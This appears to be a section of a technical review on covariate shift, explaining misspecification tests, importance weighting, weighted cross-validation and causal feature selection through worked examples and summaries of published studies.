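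A model is a dominant strategy if, under every weighting in $W$, its loss is no higher than that of any other model in the class. This is weaker than pointwise domination, which requires the same at every input. If a dominant strategy exists, the analyst does not need to correct for any of the shifts in $W$.

To test whether a dominant model exists, the analyst fits the model twice, once in the ordinary way and once to minimise the worst-case loss, and compares the worst-case losses of the two fits. The test relies on a theorem that if a dominant model exists and equal weights lie in the interior of $W$, then the ordinary fit is also dominant. For any two models, the difference in loss is a linear function of the weights. The dominant model's loss minus the ordinary fit's loss is never positive, and it is zero at equal weights because the ordinary fit has the lowest loss there. A linear function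 that is never positive on $W$ and equals zero at an interior point is zero everywhere, so the two models tie under all the weightings. If the ordinary fit has a higher worst-case loss than the robust fit, then no model in the class has the lowest loss under every shift.

Equal losses do not prove the opposite. Wen and colleagues call the exceptions "rather contrived" and encountered none in their experiments, but the worked example is one if the adversary can only move weight between the lower and upper halves of the range of $x_1$. The ordinary fit has an error of 1 unit on each half, so no choice of weights raises its error. No other line can have a lower worst-case error, because its average over the two halves would then be below 1, and the ordinary fit already has the lowest average. The test therefore shows no gap, although a line fitted to the lower half alone would cut the error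 there to 1/16 of a unit. Comparing the slopes on the two halves would reveal the problem.

A less restricted adversary does produce a gap in this example. If it can put all the weight on any input, the ordinary fit's worst case is 5 units, at the ends of the range, while the line $x_1 - 1/8$ has a worst case of 2.8. The result therefore depends on how the analyst defines $W$. Wen and colleagues chose an adversary of medium strength. They note that with a very weak adversary, no dataset would appear to need correction, and with a very strong one, every dataset would, because no model is exactly right on real data.

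The first check of the test used 500 simulated points with inputs between −1.5 and 2. When the true relationship was a straight line, the ordinary and robust fits had almost the same worst-case loss, however narrow the adversary's bumps were. Their worst-case losses differed clearly when the true relationship was the cubic $x^3 - x + 1$, even with fairly wide bumps.

They then applied linear models to eight classification datasets from the public UCI repository, to data on the fuel consumption of 392 cars, and to the survival times of 1,523 cancer patients with 40 features each. The gap was statistically significant only for the car data and a dataset on liver disorders. Neither gap remained significant when they replaced the linear model with a flexible one based on Gaussian kernels.

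The test also helped to predict when a correction would reduce the loss. Wen and colleagues created shifted test sets, including cancer data with different mixes of genders and disease stages, and weighted the training cases to better match the test inputs. Weighting reduced the loss on the liver and car data. On data where the linear model had already done well, weighting did not significantly reduce the loss and sometimes increased it. But the test gives one result for the whole model, so the analyst needs the traces to identify the fragile feature.

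### What these tests cannot detect

All of these tests can find curvature only where there is training data. Weights can make rare inputs common, but they cannot create inputs that never occurred. For example, $x_1^2$ and $x_1|x_1|$ are equal on [0, 1], so no weighting of cases in that range can distinguish them. The corn forecaster with no fields above 29°C would see a nearly flat trace for temperature and might conclude that the feature is safe.

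The tests are also limited to the recorded features. Suppose the braking analyst records only the gap to the car ahead. On open roads, average braking distance is close to a linear function of the gap, so the diagnostic would show little, but the model would still fail in dense traffic. Weighting the data by gap doesn't change how braking distance depends on the gap, whereas moving to dense traffic does.

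Even inside the support, noise can hide the bend. Suppose the noise in the worked example has a variance $\sigma^2$, and the analyst adds $x_1^2$ to the regression and tests its coefficient. This is the most favourable case, since the added term has exactly the right shape. For an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level, the required sample size is about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{E[\eta^2]},$$

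where $E[\eta^2] = 1/180$ is the mean squared nonlinearity. With $\sigma^2 = 0.1$ this gives about 140 observations. Comparing the slopes on the two halves would take about 150. If the analyst has 20 features to check and tightens the significance level accordingly, the first figure rises to about 270. If the training inputs cover only half the range, [0, 0.5], it rises by a factor of 16, to about 2,260.

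A nonlinearity too small to detect can still cause large errors after the inputs shift. With the same noise, it accounts for only about 5% of the full model's mean squared error in training, but the shift to [−1, 1] multiplies that total error by seven.

Passing a test is therefore weak evidence that a model is correctly specified in general. *Model Specification Test with Unlabeled Data* (2019) proposes a test that uses inputs from the deployment distribution without their outcomes, and it treats a pass only as a sign that the model is robust to that particular shift. Even this interpretation is too strong when the sample is small or noisy, because a fragile model may also pass.

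### Explaining a failure after deployment

Once outcomes from deployment arrive, the analyst can ask why performance fell. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* offers a method called DISDE (DIstribution Shift DEcomposition). It compares training and deployment through a shared distribution of inputs, which gives most weight to inputs common in both. If $p$ and $q$ are the training and deployment densities, the shared density is proportional to $pq/(p+q)$. A classifier that learns to tell training inputs from deployment inputs supplies the weights needed to estimate it. The drop in performance then splits into three parts:

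- The change in loss from the training inputs to the shared inputs, under the training outcome rule. It is large when deployment has more of the cases that were already hard in training.
- The change in loss on the shared inputs when the outcome rule changes from training to deployment.
- The change in loss from the shared inputs to the deployment inputs, under the deployment outcome rule. It is large when the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

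The paper uses models that predict employment to show that the parts need different remedies. When the training data contained only people up to the age of 25, the third part accounted for most of the loss. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. When young people were merely overrepresented, the first part was larger, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. In the West Virginia and Maryland case, where the second part was large, recording education raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%.

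In the two-feature example, the shared distribution is the training distribution, so DISDE would assign the whole increase of 120 units to the third part. That diagnosis is correct, but the suggested remedy, collecting the missing cases and retraining, would fix only part of the problem, because a refitted straight line would still not use $x_1$. *ShapShift* (2026), which reviews tools of this kind, calls splits into input shift and outcome-rule shift coarse-grained. These splits do not identify which feature has the wrong functional form.

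Other methods first account for input shift and attribute any remaining deterioration to a changed outcome rule. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration in Credit Risk Model Validation* (2026) does this for models that separate good borrowers from bad ones. It checks whether a change in the mix of borrowers explains the deterioration, then whether covariate shift does, and attributes the remainder to degradation of the model itself. The remainder may wrongly include errors from a poor fit outside the training support, because no weighting of the training data can reproduce them.

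*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes a direct test of whether only the inputs have shifted, which uses a small labelled sample from deployment. The analyst weights the training cases to match the deployment inputs, then compares the distribution of the model's errors in the two samples. A clear difference means that the outcome rule has changed or that the weights are wrong. Matching distributions do not prove that the rule is unchanged or that the weights are right, since a changed rule can leave the sizes of the errors the same.

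In *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026) present SGShift, a method for finding features whose relationship with the outcome has changed. It keeps the trained model's predictions fixed and uses labelled deployment data to fit a correction that involves as few features as possible. They tested it on three hospital datasets in which they had altered the outcome rule for a few known features. The best version scored 0.86 to 0.99 at separating altered from unaltered features, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best competing method in each setting scored 0.76 to 0.83. On real data about hospital admissions with COVID-19, the top-ranked feature was respiratory failure, which became less strongly associated with admission after the Omicron variant appeared. This agrees with clinical reports that Omicron caused less severe lung disease.

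SGShift treats the need for a correction as a sign that the rule has changed, which can be wrong when the model is misspecified. In the worked example the rule stays the same, but the kept fit needs a correction of $1/2 - x_1$ in deployment, so a linear version of SGShift would wrongly report that the effect of $x_1$ had changed. Lyu and colleagues offer a variant for such cases, which fits one correction shared by training and deployment and a second one for deployment only. It helps here only if the shared correction can include $x_1^2$. That correction can then be $x_1^2 - x_1 + 1/6$, which repairs the model on both datasets, so no deployment-only correction is needed.

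Lyu and colleagues also checked whether covariate shift could account for the drops in performance in their real datasets. Weighting the training cases towards the deployment inputs recovered at most 15% of the lost performance, and they concluded that input shift alone did not explain the drops. They acknowledge that their samples were probably too small for weighting to work well. The worked example gives another reason to doubt their conclusion, because weighting would recover none of the lost performance there even though only the inputs changed.

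## Choosing features when the deployment inputs are known

An analyst often has deployment inputs before any deployment outcomes. The corn forecaster, for example, can get temperature and soil records from the hot region months before the harvest. The analyst can combine these inputs with the training outcomes to estimate any model's deployment error, as long as the training data contain some cases like the ones in deployment.

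### Why weighting gives the deployment error

Take a fixed model $f$ and a loss $\ell$, such as the squared difference between prediction and outcome. Its expected loss in deployment is

$$E_{\text{deploy}}[\ell(f(X), Y)] = \iint \ell(f(x), y)\, p(y \mid x)\, p_{\text{deploy}}(x)\, dy\, dx.$$

Multiply and divide by the training density of the inputs, and write $w(x) = p_{\text{deploy}}(x)/p_{\text{train}}(x)$ for the importance weight:

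$$= \iint w(x)\, \ell(f(x), y)\, p(y \mid x)\, p_{\text{train}}(x)\, dy\, dx = E_{\text{train}}[w(X)\, \ell(f(X), Y)].$$

The average weighted loss in training therefore equals the average loss in deployment. An input that is five times as common in deployment as in training gets a weight of five. This equality holds if the outcome rule $p(y \mid x)$ is the same in both settings and the training density is positive wherever the deployment density is positive. The model does not have to be correctly specified. With unlimited data, choosing the model with the smallest weighted loss gives the same result as refitting on deployment data.

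In practice the analyst has to estimate the weights. Dividing one estimated density by another works badly, because a small error in a low training density can produce a huge weight. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) instead estimate the ratio directly in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*. In *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, Huang, Smola and colleagues use kernel mean matching, which chooses weights that bring the averages of many functions of the training inputs close to their averages in deployment.

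### Shimodaira's cubic example

Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced this use of weighting in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). One of the paper's examples fits a straight line to a cubic curve. Huang and colleagues reuse this example and give the values. The outcome is $y = -x + x^3$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The inputs are normally distributed, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5 in training, and mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3 in deployment.

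For normally distributed inputs, the best slope is the average of the curve's local slopes, which here are $-1 + 3x^2$. The average of $x^2$ is 0.5 in training and 0.09 in deployment, so the best slope is 0.5 in training and −0.73 in deployment. The line from training therefore slopes the wrong way in deployment, where its mean squared misfit is 0.203, compared with 0.052 for a constant prediction of zero.

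Full weighting corrects the line but makes the fit depend on fewer cases. Shimodaira therefore considered tempered weights, $w(x)^\lambda$, where $\lambda = 0$ gives the ordinary fit and $\lambda = 1$ gives full weighting. With unlimited data, the cubic example gives:

| Weights | Best line | Misfit in deployment | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ($\lambda = 0$) | $-0.25 + 0.50x$ | 0.203 | 100% |
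| Half ($\lambda = 0.5$) | $-0.005 - 0.55x$ | 0.007 | 61% |
| Full ($\lambda = 1$) | $-0.73x$ | 0.004 | 42% |

Half weights already remove almost all of the avoidable misfit. By a rough large-sample calculation, they also predict better than full weights when there are fewer than about 30 training cases, because their fit is less noisy.

Shimodaira proved that this pattern is general. In large samples, full weights are optimal if the model is misspecified, and equal weights are optimal if it is correct. In moderate samples the best choice lies in between. To find it, Shimodaira adapted Akaike's information criterion, a standard score for comparing models that adds a penalty for each fitted parameter. Kimura and Hino (2023), in *Information Geometrically Generalized Covariate Shift Adaptation*, use a generalised version of the adapted score, which has the form

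$$-2\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i) \log p(y_i \mid x_i, \hat\theta) + 2\,\text{tr}(J H^{-1}).$$

The first term measures how badly the fitted model $\hat\theta$ predicts the fully weighted training cases, whatever weights the analyst used for fitting. The second term corrects for testing the model on the cases it was fitted to. $H$ is the average second derivative of the loss used for fitting, and $J$ is the average product of two gradients, one from the fully weighted loss and one from the loss used for fitting. If there is no shift and the model is correct, the trace is the number of parameters, and the score reduces to Akaike's. Large weights make the trace larger, so full weighting scores better only if it improves the fit enough to offset the larger trace.

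The correction has to allow for misspecified models. Most scores of this type assume that each candidate model contains the true model. According to *Conditional Akaike information under covariate shift with application to small area estimation* (2015), this assumption usually does little harm because the likelihood part of the score is a reasonable estimate of the error by itself. Under covariate shift, the likelihood part is not a reasonable estimate, and a score derived under that assumption was badly biased for models that were too simple, which are the models in which a feature can turn harmful.

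Kimura and Hino also describe relative weights, another way to flatten weights besides tempering. Relative weights divide the deployment density by a mixture of the training and deployment densities, so they have an upper limit. Kimura and Hino place tempered and relative weights in one family with two adjustable parameters, and report that searching this family gave better predictions than either kind alone.

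### Weighted cross-validation for a feature set

Cross-validation fits a model on part of the training data and measures its error on the rest. Ordinary cross-validation estimates the error on training inputs, so in the two-feature example it would give $x_1$ and $x_2$ the same score. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, multiply each held-out loss by the case's importance weight. An analyst can use their method to choose features as follows:

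1. Estimate a weight for each training case from the training and deployment inputs, using all recorded features.
2. Split the training cases into, say, ten parts.
3. For each candidate feature set, fit the model on nine parts, compute the losses on the tenth, and multiply them by the weights. Repeat this for each part and average the results.
4. Choose the feature set with the lowest average.

Sugiyama and colleagues prove that when each held-out part is a single case, the expected score equals the expected deployment error of a model fitted on $n - 1$ cases. The proof applies the weighting identity to the held-out case, which is independent of the model fitted without it. The result holds for any loss, model class or fitting method, provided the weights are known and finite. The analyst can therefore fit the model with tempered weights or none, but the held-out losses need full weights,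 because tempered ones would estimate the error on some distribution between training and deployment.

The first step uses all recorded features because a smaller set may not satisfy covariate shift. In the braking example, the gap $v$ has the same distribution on open roads and in dense traffic, so weights computed from $v$ alone would all equal 1. The model that uses only $v$ would then score 0.94 units when its true deployment error is 31.1. Weights computed from speed and gap together give the right answer in principle, but here they vary far too much to be usable.

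Sugiyama and colleagues tested the method on a different choice, the strength of tempering. In a simulation, they fitted straight lines to a curve with 150 noisy cases. The inputs had mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 in training, and mean 2 and standard deviation 0.25 in deployment. They let each method choose $\lambda$ from 0, 0.1 and so on up to 1, and repeated this 1,000 times:

| How $\lambda$ was chosen | Regression: squared error | Classification: error rate |
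|---|---|---|
| Best possible choice | 0.069 | 9.0% |
| Weighted cross-validation | 0.077 | 10.8% |
| Ordinary cross-validation | 0.356 | 13.2% |

The noise alone contributes 0.0625 to the regression errors, so weighted cross-validation came close to the lowest error any method could achieve. The test was severe because, at full weight, the 150 cases provide only about as much information as ten unweighted ones. The classification column comes from a second simulation with 500 training cases and two features. In both simulations, using densities estimated from data instead of the true ones raised the errors only slightly.

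The gains on real data were smaller. Sugiyama and colleagues used 14 data sets of brain signals from five people, which a computer classified as one of two intended commands. Because the signals change between recording sessions, the researchers estimated the weights from the first half of a new session and tested on the second half. Compared with an unweighted classifier, weighting with $\lambda$ chosen by weighted cross-validation lowered the error rate in five data sets, raised it in one and made no difference in eight. The largest improvement was from 22.5% to 17.5%. Weighted cross-validation did better than ordinary cross-validation in three data sets and never did worse. For each person, weighting tended to help more when the inputs had shifted further.

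These experiments do not show how well the method chooses features, which Sugiyama and colleagues left for future work. The researchers also point out that a score can be right on average and still lead to poor choices if it varies too much from sample to sample. This danger is greater when choosing feature sets, because 20 features give about a million sets to compare, and the lowest of many noisy scores is likely to be low partly by luck.

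### The two-feature example with some overlap

In the original example, with $y = x_1^2 + x_2$, no training case had a negative $x_1$. Suppose instead that $x_1$ is uniform on [−1, 0] in a share $q = 0.01$ of the training cases and uniform on [0, 1] in the rest. In deployment, $x_1$ is again uniform on [−1, 1].

The deployment density of $x_1$ is 1/2 everywhere. The training density is 0.01 for negative values and 0.99 for positive ones, so the weights are 50 and about 0.51. The average squared weight is $1/(4q(1-q))$, so the effective sample size is $4q(1-q)$, or about 4%, of the actual sample size.

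The table gives each feature set's scores with unlimited data, in units of 1/180 as before. The last two columns use weighted held-out losses, so their scores equal the true deployment errors.

| Features | Ordinary score | Weighted score, ordinary fit | Weighted score, weighted fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| $x_1$ | 18.1 | 110 | 31 |
| $x_2$ | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Both | 3.1 | 95 | 16 |

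The few negative cases barely change the ordinary scores. Alone, $x_1$ has an R-squared of 0.42 and $x_2$ has 0.48, and the model with both features still looks best by a wide margin. Weighting the held-out losses shows that the ordinary fit with both features would have a deployment error of 95. If the analyst also weights the fit, the slope on $x_1$ falls from 0.88 to 0, and adding $x_1$ to $x_2$ makes no difference. Either way, the analyst would choose $x_2$ alone based on the weighted scores.

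Tempering works less well here than in the cubic example. With half weights, the effective sample size rises to 60%, but the slope on $x_1$ is still 0.41 and the model with both features has a deployment error of 31, no better than predicting a constant.

With 1,000 training cases, about ten have a negative $x_1$, and those ten carry half of the total weight. The score of 95 then has a standard error of about 43, which makes it a poor estimate of the error. But it would rarely fall below the score of $x_2$ alone, so the analyst would still usually make the right choice. With 100 training cases, there is a 37% chance that none has a negative $x_1$. All the weights are then equal, and weighted cross-validation picks both features, as ordinary cross-validation does.

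If $q = 0$, no weighting can help. The density ratio is 1/2 for every training case, so the weights change neither the fit nor the ranking of the feature sets. The weights average 1/2 instead of 1 because half of the deployment cases lie outside the training support. Many methods rescale the weights to average 1, which hides this warning sign, so the analyst should also check directly whether deployment inputs fall where there are no training cases.

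### When weighting is worth its cost

If the model is correct, weighting increases sampling error and brings no benefit. Suppose the true outcome in the overlapping example were linear, $y = x_1 + x_2$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The ordinary and weighted fits would then approach the same line, and only their sampling error would differ. In large samples, that error would add about $8.2\,\sigma^2/n$ to the deployment error of the ordinary fit and $75.8\,\sigma^2/n$ to that of the weighted fit, about nine times as much.

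This agrees with Ge and colleagues' result that unweighted maximum likelihood is optimal when the model class is correct. Their result covers every possible method and holds in finite samples, whereas Shimodaira compared unweighted maximum likelihood only with weighted versions, in very large samples. For misspecified classes, Ge and colleagues prove an error bound for weighted maximum likelihood when the importance weights are bounded, and show that no method can do better in certain worst cases.

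The analyst rarely knows which case applies, so Zhang and colleagues avoid choosing a single $\lambda$. They fit the same model with several values of $\lambda$ and average the predictions, using the training data and the deployment inputs to set the weights. If the model is misspecified, this average predicts about as well in large samples as the best possible average of the fits. If the model is correct, a penalty moves nearly all the weight to the fits close to ordinary least squares. In their simulations, averaging often predicted better than choosing a single $\lambda$.

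Averaging cannot make the model curved, though, because an average of straight lines is a straight line. In the overlapping example, the slope on $x_1$ would lie between 0 and 0.88, and the best combination would still have an error of 16. To do better, the analyst has to add $x_1^2$ to the candidate features.

More flexible models have a milder form of the problem. Liu and Guo (2025), in *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression*, study a family of methods that includes kernel ridge regression, which fits smooth curves and penalises roughness. They call such a model misspecified when the true function is too rough to belong to the class. Functions in the class can still come arbitrarily close to the true function, so the weighted fit approaches it as the data grow, whereas the misfit of a straight line fitted to $x_1^2$ never disappears. Liu and Guo prove that the fit converges at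 the best possible rate if the weights have an upper limit and the true function belongs to the class. For weights without a limit, they truncate the largest ones and prove nearly optimal rates when the class contains the true function, and somewhat weaker results when it doesn't.

Amortila and colleagues offer an alternative to weighting that does not require the deployment inputs. It is meant for classes with a model that stays within $\varepsilon$ of the truth everywhere, where least squares can still magnify the misfit after a shift, a failure they call misspecification amplification. Their method, disagreement-based regression, compares models in pairs. For each pair, it counts the squared errors only on inputs where the two predictions differ by at least a threshold $\tau$, which must be at least $3\varepsilon$. It then selects the model whose worst comparison with any rival is least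 bad:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\ |f(x_i) - g(x_i)| \ge \tau} \left[(f(x_i) - y_i)^2 - (g(x_i) - y_i)^2\right].$$

In the earlier class with two models, A misses the true average by 0.05 everywhere, while B is exact on 99% of the training inputs but misses by 0.5 on the other 1%. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\tau = 0.15$, the method excludes the 99% from the comparison because the two predictions differ there by only 0.05. A is far more accurate on the remaining 1%, so the method selects A, although the two models tie under least squares.

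Amortila and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the method's misfit in deployment is at most a constant times $\varepsilon^2$, however large the importance weights are. With finite data, the sampling error still grows with the largest weight. The basic version requires the analyst to know $\varepsilon$, but they give an extension that works without it.

The guarantee depends on how well the best model in the class fits. Every straight line is at least 1/2 away from $x_1^2$ somewhere on [−1, 1], so $\varepsilon^2$ is at least 1/4, or 45 units, while dropping $x_1$ leaves an error of 16 units. The method protects against choosing a bad model when the class contains a good one, but in the two-feature example no linear model uses $x_1$ well.

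### Many features and unstable weights

Importance weights become more variable as the number of features grows. In *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Maia Polo and Vicente (2020) consider $d$ independent normal features, each with a variance of 1, whose means all shift by $\delta$. The effective sample size is then the actual sample size multiplied by $e^{-d\delta^2}$. If each mean shifts by half a standard deviation, the effective sample size is 78% of the actual size with one feature, 8% with ten and 0.7% with twenty. It falls this far, even though each shift is modest, because very few training cases resemble a typical deployment case in all twenty features at once.

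They also adapt a known bound on how far the weighted training error can fall below the true deployment error. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the effective share. In simulations where only the first feature affected the outcome, weighted decision trees predicted worse as the number of irrelevant features grew, even with a million training cases and exact weights. Irrelevant features usually do little harm to decision trees, so Maia Polo and Vicente attribute most of the decline to the weights.

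Their remedy is to select features first and compute the weights from only those features. They proved that this cannot lower the effective sample size, as long as the selection does not depend on the data used for fitting. They tested it on ten real data sets, most of which they padded with random noise to a total of 32 features, and created shifts that left an effective sample size below 1% of the actual one. They first selected the feature with the most estimated information about the outcome in training, then kept adding the next most informative until the gain was less than 1% or they had 15 features. Weighting after selection consistently predicted better than weighting with all features, and often beat even the true weights on all features by a large margin.

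This test favours selection because most of the data sets contained many pure-noise features. Maia Polo and Vicente also kept only the simulations in which the shift did the most damage. They acknowledge that removing features can discard useful information, and that covariate shift may no longer hold for the features that remain.

Both can go wrong when the analyst scores features on training data. In a reversed version of the two-feature example, $x_1$ is uniform on [−1, 1] in training and on [0, 1] in deployment. Its linear score in training is zero, so a selector that uses linear scores discards it, even though it would be very useful in deployment. The correct weights are 2 for positive $x_1$ and 0 for negative $x_1$, and with these weights the model with both features has an error of 1. If the analyst drops $x_1$ before computing the weights, all the weights equal 1, because the remaining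 feature, $x_2$, has not shifted. The effective sample size rises from 50% to 100%, but the error rises from 1 to 16.

Maia Polo and Vicente's selector would keep $x_1$ in this case, because it measures nonlinear as well as linear association. But it measures both on the training inputs. Suppose irrigation affects yields only in hot fields, which make up 1% of the training data and half of the deployment data. Irrigation would add very little information about yields in the training data, and a rule that stops adding features when the gain is below 1% could easily leave it out.

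A safer approach is to score the candidate sets with weighted cross-validation and simplify the weights separately. For the weighting identity to hold, the weights have to include every feature that affects the outcome given the others, and every feature the candidate model uses. Leaving out the other features introduces no bias. In the example with twenty shifted features, if only the first affects the outcome and the model uses only that one, weights computed from it alone are correct and raise the effective share from 0.7% to 78%. The training data can suggest which features to leave out, but the data are least reliable about features that matter mainly in rare cases. The analyst therefore also needs subject knowledge, such as an agronomist's view of what affects corn in extreme heat.

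## Choosing features when the deployment inputs are unknown

Weighted cross-validation needs a sample of deployment inputs. The manufacturer mentioned earlier has none, because it must choose its product's sensors before it has any customers. It can keep every feature that some plausible shift would make useful, keep only features whose link to the outcome stays the same across several training settings, or keep all the features. If it can wait until each customer supplies inputs, it can also choose a different set of features for each customer.

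### Keeping every feature that a plausible shift would need

Hanada and colleagues describe the plausible shifts through importance weights. Each of the $n$ training cases has a weight $w_i$ between $1-\delta$ and $1+\delta$, where $\delta$ is below 1, and the weights add up to $n$. For any such weights, a customer who refits the model on the manufacturer's data minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,(y_i - b_0 - b'x_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |b_j|.$$

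The second term is an L1 penalty, which sets the coefficients of weak features to exactly zero. The manufacturer needs every sensor that has a nonzero coefficient for at least one set of weights in the range. It cannot refit the model for infinitely many sets of weights, so the method searches for features whose coefficient is provably zero throughout the range.

The proof starts from a property of the refitted model. If $r_i$ is its error on case $i$, feature $j$ has a zero coefficient whenever

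$$\left|\,2\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\, r_i\, x_{ij}\right| < \lambda.$$

In words, a feature is not worth its penalty if it is only weakly related to what the model leaves unexplained. The errors $r_i$ change with the weights, but the manufacturer can limit them without refitting:

1. Fit the model once with equal weights.
2. Use that fit to compute an upper and a lower bound on the best penalised loss under new weights. The closer the bounds, the closer the refitted model's errors must be to known values.
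3. For each feature, compute a limit that the left side of the inequality cannot exceed for any weights in the range.
4. Remove the feature if this limit is below $\lambda$.

The limits are cautious, so the method may keep unnecessary sensors. But it never removes a feature that a refitted model in the range would use, and this holds for the data at hand, not only in large samples.

The reversed version of the two-feature example shows the benefit. In training, $x_1$ is uniform on [−1, 1], so its best slope is zero and an ordinary L1-penalised fit drops it. With $\delta = 0.5$, a customer's data could contain three times as many positive as negative values of $x_1$. The best unpenalised slope would then be 0.15, so the method keeps $x_1$ if $\lambda$ is small enough.

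The guarantee covers only models that customers refit. Equal weights are always in the range, so the method keeps every feature that the training fit uses, including fragile ones. In the original example it keeps both features, although without refitting, the training fit predicts far worse on [−1, 1] than $x_2$ alone. That shift is also outside any range the method allows, because half of the deployment inputs never occur in training.

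Hanada and colleagues tested the method on 16 public data sets with between 12 and 2,000 features. They report only the share of features removed, which was larger for narrow ranges and strong penalties. They did not measure prediction error, because removing these features cannot change the refitted model. All the ranges were narrow, with $\delta$ at most about $1/n$. With 1,000 cases, $\delta$ would be at most about 0.001, and the slope on $x_1$ in the reversed example would reach only 0.00025. The experiments therefore don't show how many sensors a manufacturer could leave out if it expected shifts large enough to reverse the order of two features.

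### Keeping features whose link to the outcome is stable

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use data from several training settings, such as different regions or experiments. They assume that some set of features $S^*$ predicts the outcome through a linear rule with the same coefficients and the same noise distribution in every setting. In a linear system, the direct causes of the outcome form such a set, as long as nothing that differs between settings acts on the outcome directly. The procedure, invariant causal prediction, has four steps:

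1. List every subset of the features, including the empty set.
2. For each subset and each setting, fit a linear regression on the other settings and predict the outcomes in this one.
3. Reject the subset if the errors in any setting are larger than chance would explain, at an overall significance level $\alpha$.
4. Output the features that all the remaining subsets have in common.

With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the output contains only features in $S^*$, because the test rejects $S^*$ with probability at most $\alpha$. If $S^*$ is not rejected, the features common to all unrejected sets must belong to it. The output may omit some features in $S^*$. With a single setting, nothing can vary, so the empty set is not rejected and the output is empty. Adding more varied settings can only increase the number of causes the procedure can identify.

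In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) argue for predicting from stable features. They assume that covariate shift holds for a subset of the features and prove that predicting from this subset is optimal when an adversary chooses the deployment distribution. The adversary can always choose a distribution in which the other features add no information beyond the subset, and then no predictor can beat the average outcome given the features in the subset. A linear model can make this prediction only if that average is linear in those features.

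Curvature also interferes with the selection. In the braking example, speed $s$ alone determines the braking distance $s^2$. Suppose speeds lie in [0, 0.5] in one training setting and in [0.5, 1] in the other. The best slope is 0.5 in the first and 1.5 in the second, so the test rejects speed, although it is the only cause. Now suppose the settings are open roads and dense traffic, with the same distribution of speeds in both. Speed passes and the gap to the car ahead fails, as they should. But braking distances also have the same distribution in both settings, so the empty set passes too and the output is empty.

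Peters and colleagues also offer a faster test that fits one line to all the data and compares the mean and variance of its errors across settings. The test would accept speed for the slow and fast cars, but only because the pooled line happens to have the same errors in both halves of the range.

Rejecting a true cause does not always hurt prediction. In the two-feature example, suppose $x_1$ is uniform on [0, 1] in one setting and on [−1, 1] in the other, and $x_2$ is more spread out in the second. The slope on $x_1$ changes from 1 to 0, so every subset with $x_1$ fails. $x_2$ alone passes because $x_1^2$ has the same distribution in both settings and acts like noise. The procedure therefore outputs $x_2$, which is the right choice for a straight-line model that must work in both settings. But if $x_1$ later moved to [1, 2], leaving it out would make predictions worse.

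If the test rejects the true set, the guarantee no longer holds. *Invariant Causal Prediction with Local Models* (2024) points out that the output can then include features that are not causes, and is more likely to miss real causes. In its simulations, both errors became more common when the noise had heavier tails than the test assumed.

In *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017) replace the linear condition with a more general one, that the setting gives no further information about the outcome once the features in the subset are known. Of the several tests of this condition they compared, one that worked well across many simulations fits a flexible model to the pooled data and checks whether its errors have the same distribution in every setting. Speed passes this test across slow and fast cars because one curve can fit both.

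No useful test of this more general condition is known to keep its false rejection rate below the chosen level in every case, and the methods rarely identified all the causes when there were more than two. When features are strongly correlated, the subsets {1, 3} and {2, 3} may both pass. Their only common member is 3, although at least one of 1 and 2 must also be a cause. Heinze-Deml and colleagues therefore also report groups of features that must contain at least one cause. In United Nations fertility data, with continents as settings and nine candidate features, their method identified child mortality as a key cause, in agreement with earlier research.

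### Keeping all features

The largest comparison of these strategies favours keeping every feature. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) used 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They trained models on some of each task's domains, which are natural groups such as regions or schools, and tested them on another.

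For each task, Nastl and Hardt sorted the features using published research and, for some medical tasks, a doctor's advice. They counted a feature as causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the feature. A wider "arguably causal" selection added features with a plausible effect on the outcome. For diabetes, four of the 25 features were causal: education, past smoking, sex and marital status. The wider selection had 17 features, including body mass index and exercise. Another six, including high blood pressure, were probably consequences of diabetes. For each feature set, they tuned up to 23 learning methods and kept the models that were most accurate on the training domains.

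In all 16 tasks, models with all features had the highest accuracy in both the training domains and the new one, within the margin of error. The wider causal selection likewise did at least as well as the narrow one. The other results point the same way:

- The drop in accuracy from the training domains to the new one was significantly smaller with all features than with causal features in seven tasks. Causal features had the smaller drop in only one task, hospital mortality, where the model simply predicted the more common outcome.
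- Adding probable consequences of the outcome to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks that had such features.
- Learning methods designed to find stable relationships never beat standard models trained on the wider causal selection, in the eight tasks where they could run.
- Invariant causal prediction found any causes at all in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt could apply it.

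One objection is that the causal sets were often too small to predict much. Two hospital tasks had 7,491 features, only five of which counted as causal, and in seven tasks the causal models did little more than predict the more common outcome. Results from such models are weak evidence about whether causal relationships are more stable. The wider selection is a fairer test, and its results are less one-sided. Models using all features were still the most accurate, but in 15 tasks their accuracy fell in the new domain by about as much as that of models using the wider selection.

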